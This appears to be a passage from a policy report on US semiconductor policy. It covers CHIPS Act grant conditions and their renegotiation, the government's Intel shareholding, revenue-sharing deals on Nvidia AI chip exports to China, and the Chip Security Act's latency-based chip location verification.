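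Even so, the guardrails are workable in the way that matters most for a subsidy, because companies accepted them. Ebrahimi contrasts them with a bill to screen American investment in China across many industries, which business opposition defeated. Chipmakers objected less to the guardrails because each company could weigh the grant against the expansion in China it would have to give up. But the penalty is largely untested. The Congressional Research Service found no award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or reduced by July 2026.

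### Milestones, profits and childcare

Recipients must also meet conditions on how they spend the money. Commerce pays each grant in instalments, and the company must prove that it has met a milestone before it gets the payment. Each project has its own milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production.

Three kinds of date govern the process. The first is the date by which both sides expect the company to reach a milestone, and missing it carries no penalty. The second is a due date, after which the company loses the payment for that milestone. The third is a clawback date for the whole project, after which Commerce can demand back what it has already paid if the factory is unfinished. The law also requires Commerce to recover money progressively from late projects, though the Secretary can waive this when the delay was beyond the company's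 control.

Commerce also negotiated profit-sharing terms for 27 of the first 40 projects. If a factory earns much more than its owner forecast, the government gets part of the excess. The main purpose was to discourage applicants from understating their expected profits to get larger grants.

The workforce conditions were the most controversial. The law requires training and programmes to employ disadvantaged workers. Commerce went further by adding childcare, which the U.S. Chamber Foundation described as a new requirement in the workforce plan that each applicant had to submit. The section of the law that sets up the grants does not mention childcare, which made the requirement easier to remove later.

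### Renegotiation under the Trump administration

In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to abolish the CHIPS Act. Congress did not, and the administration set out to renegotiate the awards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a grant of 4 per cent or less of a project's total cost seemed "more appropriate" than the existing terms. Only 2 of the 40 projects had grants worth 5 per cent or less. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4 per cent by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million. No company has publicly agreed to give up part of its grant.

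Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce amended its agreements with 14 recipients. Many of the changes were modest; one company, for example, moved a project to a different plot of land in the same state. Nine recipients got new workforce terms, which removed childcare requirements and gave them more freedom in how they spend training money. Commerce dropped profit sharing for two projects and changed it for a third.

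Deadlines were also negotiable. One recipient delayed two factories by two years so that it could add another that it could open sooner, and Commerce agreed to move all three kinds of date, including the clawback dates. The exchange may well have been sensible, but it shows that a company that asks early enough can have the deadline changed before the penalty applies.

The milestones seem to have worked where Commerce kept them. By April 2026, 11 companies had completed 24 milestones, about half by the expected date and all by the due date. Another 125 were in progress. Nine of these were behind schedule, but none had passed its due date. These figures exclude Intel, whose milestones Commerce had removed. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion in all, about 42 per cent of the grants it had awarded by then. Intel received $7.865 billion of that, or three-fifths, mostly under an amended contract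 that no longer tied payment to building anything.

### The Intel shareholding

Intel won a $7.865 billion grant in November 2024 for six projects. In August 2025 the government agreed to take Intel shares in return for the money it still owed the company. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies file with the securities regulator after major events, gives the terms. The government would pay $5.695 billion, the rest of the factory grant, as soon as possible, and $3.175 billion under the Secure Enclave programme as Intel did the work. It would get up to 433 million shares worth $8.9 billion, or 9.9 per cent of the company.

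Commerce also dropped most of its conditions. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the amended grant contract, lists the conditions Commerce dropped and those it kept.

| Condition on Intel's grant | Main origin | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year limit on expansion in countries of concern | Law | Kept |
| Limit on joint research and licensing | Law | Kept |
| No spending on foreign factories, dividends or share buybacks | Law | Kept |
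| Payment on completing project milestones | Contract | Removed |
| Share of excess profits | Contract | Removed |
| Workforce policies | Law and contract | Removed except where law requires them |

The conditions that survived are those that Congress wrote into law. The amendments to other awards that GAO describes also left the guardrails unchanged. The law gave less protection to the building schedule, although it requires Commerce to set a completion date for every project and recover money from late ones. Commerce amended Intel's contract to count each project as complete once Intel had spent the full amount of the grant on eligible costs. Intel had already done so, and Commerce declared all six projects complete the day it amended the contract. Intel no longer has to report progress on the original milestones.

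In exchange, the government received a holding that GAO valued at about $44.6 billion, with Intel's share price having risen to $102.99 by 15 July 2026. The paper gain of almost $36 billion is larger than all the factory grants Commerce has awarded combined. The profit-sharing term the government gave up was never likely to earn nearly as much.

The deal also adds a condition that lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its own chip manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent within five years. At the July price, the government would make about $20 billion at other shareholders' expense. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of the factories. The government can therefore use shares to enforce a condition too, at least one that both sides can state as a simple number.

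The shareholding is a weak way to influence Intel's everyday decisions. Commerce must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, except on matters that would harm Intel's relationship with the government or its ability to keep to the deal. The shareholding gives Commerce no direct say over Intel's customers or its chip designs.

The arrangement could also be less secure than an ordinary contract. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration might declare the deal unauthorised, and that the Commerce Department can change its terms unilaterally to comply with new federal laws. Intel also said that 76 per cent of its revenue came from sales abroad, where having the American government as a major shareholder could bring extra regulation. The shareholding also gives the government a financial interest in those sales. The government's share of revenue from AI chip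 sales to China provides clearer evidence of how such an interest affects export controls.

### Research awards in return for shares

Commerce changed the research programme even more, cancelling awards worth about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion. Nearly all of that was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run a national semiconductor research centre. In August 2025 Commerce declared the award void, saying that an agency may not create a corporation to do its work without specific permission from Congress. The Justice Department had earlier advised that Natcast was lawful, but reversed its position. Natcast laid off all its staff, and third parties received $64.1 million in closing costs.

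The cancellations also affected advanced packaging, one of the stages that limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. Commerce had awarded three organisations $100 million each for packaging research. It ended one award before paying anything. Another recipient completed milestones between May 2025 and February 2026, received no payment for them, and stopped work. The third had received no money by July 2026. Public support can therefore fail because the government does not meet its commitments, and a company that doubts it will be paid has less reason to accept a demanding condition.

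In September 2025 Commerce invited research proposals on new terms, under which companies might have to give the government a return, such as shares, royalties or licences to their inventions. By mid-July 2026 it had made three awards totalling $900 million, all in exchange for shares. The largest, $500 million, went to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials. Another $150 million went to xLight for a new light source for EUV lithography. If xLight succeeds, the United States will gain its own position at a chokepoint that ASML now holds alone.

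Commerce announced seven more research awards in July 2026, together worth up to $874 million, subject to further checks. GlobalFoundries could get $300 million to connect AI processors with light instead of electrical signals, and Kepler $245 million for a new kind of AI memory. The Department of Commerce (2026) will take a minority stake in each company as a condition of the money. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes the move from factories to the parts of AI computing where supply is tightest, and says that it avoids permanent state ownership. But Commerce has not said when it will sell its stakes. It has made further awards since, most recently up to $38 million for the quantum-computing company Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

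Some new factory awards also give the government shares. USA Rare Earth, which mines and processes the metals used in magnets, received a $277 million grant and gave the government shares worth the same amount. Seven of the nine factory projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026 produce metals, magnets or similar materials.

When the government gets shares worth as much as it pays, the company receives little or no subsidy. Intel made this point to its investors, who had expected the grants to reduce its future operating costs. Such awards should therefore do less than the 2024 grants to make compute cheaper, though they may still fund projects that private investors would have refused. They also give the government a lasting interest in the companies' success.

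### Who uses the chips

No published condition of a CHIPS Act award concerns who uses the chips, how much compute they supply, or whether they include features that would help a government oversee AI. There is no such condition in the law, the guardrails rule, the criteria for choosing recipients or the contract terms that GAO describes, though some details of the share agreements are confidential.

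A few provisions come close to limiting who can use the chips. An applicant must identify its customers, or the types of customer it plans to sell to, but the law does not require it to sell only to them. It must also have policies against counterfeit and relabelled chips, and a plan to deal with security risks in its supply chain. The Secure Enclave program exists to guarantee the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies a supply of chips, and places no limits on anyone else's use of them.

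The most relevant of the seven research awards from July 2026 is the second smallest. OBSIDIA Semiconductors could receive up to $34 million for equipment that detects counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them, so that buyers can trace where the parts of an AI system came from. The equipment could help a government keep reliable records of chips by establishing whether a component is genuine, but it would not show where a genuine chip has gone, which a government needs to know to stop smuggling. Congress had also told the national research centre to work on measurement techniques for supply-chain verification. Commerce still invites proposals on that subject, but by May 2026 it had no detailed plan for the centre that was supposed to lead the work.

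One reason for the omission is that factory grants do not go to designers such as Nvidia, which decide what goes into an AI chip and who may buy it. A foundry such as TSMC has little influence over how the chips it makes are used. It does know how many AI chips it makes for each customer, which would help a government track the world's supply of compute, but no published term of the programme requires recipients to report those numbers.

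## Selling AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue

Export controls limit who can use finished chips, while CHIPS Act grants do not. Since 2025, the American government has approved some sales of AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which officials were to refuse by default. The rule applied to chips above certain performance limits, so Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. After the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed. Its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it well suited to running trained models.

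In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of the company's filings. The administration then changed its mind, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported. AMD accepted the same terms for its own chip for the Chinese market.

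The payment had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court held that the government could not charge exporters a harbour tax based on the value of their cargo, because a genuine fee has to match the service provided. A percentage of revenue is more like that tax than a processing fee. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government from charging for licence applications. Nvidia told investors on an earnings call, transcribed by AlphaStreet, that the government had published no regulation codifying the payment. But the companies that owed the money wanted the licences, so they had little reason to sue.

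The arrangement brought in little money. Nvidia said on the call that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip, and Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. By November, Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library. The government's 15 per cent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

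### The H200 and the 25 per cent tariff

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The H200 matches the H100's peak speed and is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still could not be sold there.

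This time the administration put the arrangement into two legal documents, issued in mid-January 2026. The first, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Under this rule, BIS judges each application to export H200-class chips to China separately, instead of presuming that it will refuse. The rule contains no fee. The money comes from the second document, a presidential proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which puts a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain AI chips. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt.

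TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ordinarily ship it straight to China. But BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments from third countries, and it requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test each shipment before export. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where they incur the tariff because they will be re-exported. Importers who re-export goods can usually reclaim up to 99 per cent of the duty, but the proclamation rules out refunds. The laboratory must also be in American "customs territory", so the chips cannot be tested in a foreign-trade zone, where companies can hold goods without paying duty.

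An import tariff avoids the ban on licence fees and rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation justifies the tariff by citing America's dependence on foreign factories, and estimates that the country fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. That is a reason to tax chips that Americans buy from abroad, but the tariff exempts most of those and falls on chips that are about to be exported. A court could reasonably ask whether the tariff is in effect a tax on exports.

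The proclamation also prepares for a second phase of broader chip tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American production. That would be ordinary industrial policy, since the tariffs would push companies towards the factories that the CHIPS Act subsidises.

### Conditions on H200 sales

BIS measures a chip's speed by total processing performance, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. This makes speeds at different precisions comparable. The H200 reaches about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must score below 21,000, and the exporter must meet several other conditions.

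| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| Memory speed | Below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| American supply | Exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American buyers |
| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau total no more than half the computing power that American customers have received from the same model |
| Users | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and a list of remote customers from China and seven other countries |
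| Trained models | Cloud customers will not pass model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, to undisclosed users without permission |
| Testing | An American laboratory with no stake in the sale has checked the chip's specifications |

The volume limit is cumulative, so if American customers have bought a million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia can sell up to 500,000 to China. American purchases, including those made possible by a loan or tax break, therefore raise the ceiling for China. Exports also depend on American supply, so a subsidised factory that ends a shortage at home removes a reason to refuse them. Subsidies can thus loosen this control even if no official decides to relax it.

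BIS still refuses licences by default for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, can therefore seek H200s for Beijing on easier terms than for Malaysia, where American officials would probably find it easier to arrange an inspection. The rule requires exporters to vet users, but it does not require those users to test models for dangerous abilities or report large training runs.

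### What China bought

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported its first shipments in August 2026, more than eight months after Trump's announcement. They made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China under licence, although it had assumed no such revenue in its forecast.

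Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle. Within days of Trump's announcement, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Those 600,000 chips would supply nearly as much compute as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

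The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Licensed sales over the two quarters came to at most $3.3 billion, or about $5,500 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. She did not explain why. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Nvidia stopped even though Washington had approved the sales.

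### Dependence and research money

The administration's main defence is that China will be more dependent on the United States if it uses American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The underlying argument is that most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips, and moving them to Huawei's takes work. Each Chinese company that stays with Nvidia leaves Huawei with less revenue and fewer programmers who know its products.

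This argument holds only if Beijing cooperates, and it mostly has not. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Chinese officials would rather build demand for their own chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The 25 per cent tariff adds to the problem, because Nvidia must either absorb the cost or charge more while competing with Huawei. China's dependence is also useful only if Washington is willing to cut off supply, and Washington has a reason not to if it relies on the income.

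Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a better reply. He blames the controls, which he argued for years would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. By the time Washington offered the H200, China had learned over three years that American supply was unreliable. Huang may be right that earlier sales would have slowed Huawei. But that does not mean sales in 2026 would, because Beijing had already decided to rely less on Nvidia.

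Supporters also argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Nvidia hardly needs the money, since its operating income in the quarter that ended in July 2026 was $64 billion, nearly eight times its total operating expenses, which include research. The $2.4 billion it earned in China the following quarter was about 2 per cent of the revenue it had forecast. The argument may be stronger for AMD, which is much smaller, but it still concerns a company's profits and would apply equally to sales in any other country.

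### Does the money influence licensing?

The opposite concern is that officials approve sales because the government earns from them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and his "friends in the Trump administration" of standing to make money from the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her charge concerned personal gain, but the Treasury's interest is easier to trace because the tariff brings in money only when BIS approves an export. The government's shares in Intel, by contrast, can gain value whatever BIS decides about a particular sale.

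Some evidence suggests that the money mattered. The administration relaxed two controls in 2025, asking for a payment each time and a larger share for the more powerful chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump defended the H200 policy partly on the grounds that it would "benefit American taxpayers". BIS bars testing laboratories from having a financial stake in a sale, presumably because a stake could bias them, and the same reasoning applies to the government that issues the licence.

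The sums have been small, however. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is more than BIS's annual spending but less than an hour of federal spending. Washington also refused to license Blackwell chips, which Nvidia had openly asked to sell and which would have earned much more. Huang's lobbying and the negotiations with Xi could explain the change in policy on their own.

The administration's next move is weaker evidence than it appears. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News. The outlet cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year as a result. But the Treasury earned no 25 per cent tariff on chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, so closing that route cost it none of the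 income that might tempt officials.

The money probably helped the administration defend a policy that it wanted for other reasons. As sales grew, the government would be more tempted to continue the trade for the revenue. If Beijing had admitted all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong at, say, $25,000 each, the tariff could have raised $3.75 billion, and an official who proposed to stop the trade would have had to justify giving up that revenue.

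### American buyers first

The condition on American supply resembles an earlier proposal in Congress, the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks wanted companies to certify, before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern, that American buyers had had a chance to buy them and were not still waiting for their orders. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress dropped it from the final bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure. Huang said he did not remember making a comment that Banks attributed to him.

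The GAIN AI Act would have used an export rule as industrial policy. It would have given American cloud companies, start-ups and universities priority over foreign buyers without public spending, and chip companies would have borne the cost in lost or delayed sales. The benefit would have been largest in a shortage like the one in 2026, when memory chips were scarce.

The measure would have done little for safety, because its effect depended on how many buyers were waiting for chips, not on what the foreign buyer meant to do. It would have delayed a Chinese hospital's order during a shortage, but let a dangerous laboratory buy as many chips as its other licence conditions allowed when supply was plentiful. It would also have given American developers more compute, which improves safety in Jensen and colleagues' model only if better systems are not much harder to keep safe.

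### The Nvidia affair and the bills in Congress

In November 2026 Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia that the government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters in The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

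On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. These contacts show how closely the administration was involved with the company it regulates, but they do not show that it changed any licensing decision. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

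The affair revived several bills. The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks also champions, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. The bill also targets Chinese companies that use chips in overseas data centres remotely. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips.

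Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, backed adding the measures to this year's defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on the day of the hearing. Congress had not passed them by 5 December. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent.

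Of these provisions, the 30-day review most directly affects the Treasury's interest, because it would let Congress stop a sale that earns the Treasury money. Congress already has a similar window for large arms sales. To block one, it must pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never succeeded. If lawmakers use the same procedure for chips, the review would force officials to defend each sale in public but would rarely stop one. The 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips would not depend on such a vote.

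## The Chip Security Act and the tracking of exported chips

A ban on selling AI chips to China works only if chips sold to other countries stay in those countries, and many have not. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Tim Scott agreed to add to this year's defence bill, would require exporters to keep checking where their chips are after the sale.

### How the chips reach China

Smuggling usually begins with a legal purchase. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a country such as Malaysia legally imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. BIS has too few resources to trace these shipments across several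 countries.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety lobbying group, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. According to Transformer, the New York Times found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and the Financial Times traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China within three months.

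Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that American authorities broke up a ring that made $2.5 billion from smuggled chips. At the 2024 estimate's price per chip, that sum would buy 50,000 to 70,000 chips, or about a tenth of Epoch AI's median total. Authorities seem to have missed most of the trade, or at least caught it late. The authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, Nvidia's former partner in Singapore. The New York Times reported that an earlier Commerce Department inquiry into the company stopped after Nvidia became involved, according to *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Megaspeed says that no verifiable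 evidence supports the reports about its business.

Nvidia has changed its account of chip smuggling. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026 the company called the diversion "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" compared with the compute China already had. By December Huang was telling senators that smuggling did happen. If Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips made up about a third of all Chinese compute, the company's October description was also badly wrong.

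### What the bill requires

The bill covers advanced AI chips that already fall under export controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that an early draft left out consumer hardware and "edge devices", which run AI outside data centres. The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips in American data centres.

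Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. In the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026, this could be periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, a signal that the chip sends to prove its location, or a certificate from an American company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

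Supporters and critics of the Chip Security Act disagree about who would choose the security mechanism. Dorsey says the companies would, while Rehman, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, says Commerce would. The Act would direct the Commerce Secretary to require "a chip security mechanism", so who chooses probably depends on the rule Commerce writes.

The choice between certificates, inspections and signals from the chip matters because they differ greatly in strength. A certificate from Amazon about its own data centre in Malaysia would be some evidence, and a Malaysian shell company could not sign one. But a certificate is still a company's word about its own conduct. Inspections are better, though Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections often are. An operator who knew the date could fill the racks with borrowed or dummy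 equipment. A signal from the chip depends less on anyone's honesty. According to Bot Mutiny, CSET found in September 2026 that it would also be the most cost-effective option.

Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, the mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country. They would also have to report signs of tampering. The CAIS Action Fund describes a narrower duty to report only credible evidence of diversion. The committee's wording is better suited to detecting smuggling, because a smuggled chip will most likely stop responding, and a lack of response alone is weak evidence of diversion.

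The bill does not require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Commerce must study stronger mechanisms and may require them later. CSIS lists slowing a chip down among the more invasive measures that the draft left for study. The dates in the bill have slipped since its introduction.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
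|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the study supports them | Optional, within two years of the study | December 2030 |

Rehman blames pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' main lobby group, for the delays, but offers no direct evidence. The dates are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner.

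The bill also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip that leaves the country. This provision would do more than any other in the bill for AI safety, as distinct from the American lead over China. A government that knows where the world's large clusters are can find developers who ignore a reporting threshold. Rehman adds that such records could help verify a future treaty.

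### From introduction to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced the House version on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Its sponsor was Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. In July the White House's AI Action Plan backed the idea of location checks on advanced chips. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would have attached the bill to that year's defence bill, but the amendment did not become law.

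The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million over the first several years. It judged that the cost to companies would be less than roughly $200 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate on business as expensive.

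In June, Huizenga tried again to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. By mid-July lawmakers were adding all three chip measures to the bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Faisal reports that Scott's approval on 3 December was the last one needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 5 December, though, the Act was not yet law, and its final wording may differ from the committee's. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) opens with a Commerce study of possible mechanisms, which would begin on the day of enactment.

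### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Satellite positioning would not work, because the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

1. The chip carries a secret key. It can use the key to sign a message, and a server can confirm from the signature which chip replied.
2. A "landmark" server, at a known place, sends the chip a new random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
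3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, measures the round trip and works out how far away the chip could possibly be.

The last step uses a simple formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply takes 20 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 10 travelling each way, so a chip connected by fibre is within about 2,000 kilometres. A smuggler might use a radio or satellite link, which can be faster than fibre, but no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip must be under 3,000 kilometres away.

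Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from the landmark, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply by fibre and about 17 by any route. A 20-millisecond reply therefore makes Shenzhen unlikely but does not strictly rule it out. A reply within 13 milliseconds, which a chip in Johor should easily manage, rules out even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, by any route. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap.

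This method is hard to fool from a distance. As Dorsey explains, an attacker can add delay to a signal but cannot remove it. Added delay makes the circle larger, which looks suspicious, and relaying the landmark's message to a chip in China also adds delay. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in another machine near the landmark, or take over the landmark itself, so the security of the key matters more than the accuracy of the clock.

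Honest owners can fail the check too. Every extra millisecond of network delay adds 100 kilometres to the fibre estimate, so a distant landmark or poor connection may produce a false alarm. Chips in "air-gapped" data centres, which are cut off from outside networks for security, cannot respond at all. For these, the CAIS Action Fund points to inspection and certification, which the bill offers as alternatives. A smuggler could falsely claim to run an air-gapped site, so inspectors would need to visit these sites in particular.

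A chip's location also doesn't show how it is used. If a Chinese developer rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip passes every location check because it is where it is supposed to be. The November 2026 rules on remote access are therefore needed as well. Location checks do little about chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to respond.

### Tests, cost and Nvidia's own system

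Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. Dorsey says it can identify the country a chip is in without any change to the hardware. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while the CAIS Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles. Either would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore.

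The method would be cheap. IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost under $1 million and that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is less than the launch price of 400 H100s. IAPS also thinks that a rollout could take as little as six months, whereas a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years.

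Nvidia has a similar system. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for customers to monitor their chips, and it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. The tool uses data from servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Location checks can therefore run at a useful scale, but until recently they were optional, and smugglers presumably did not take part.

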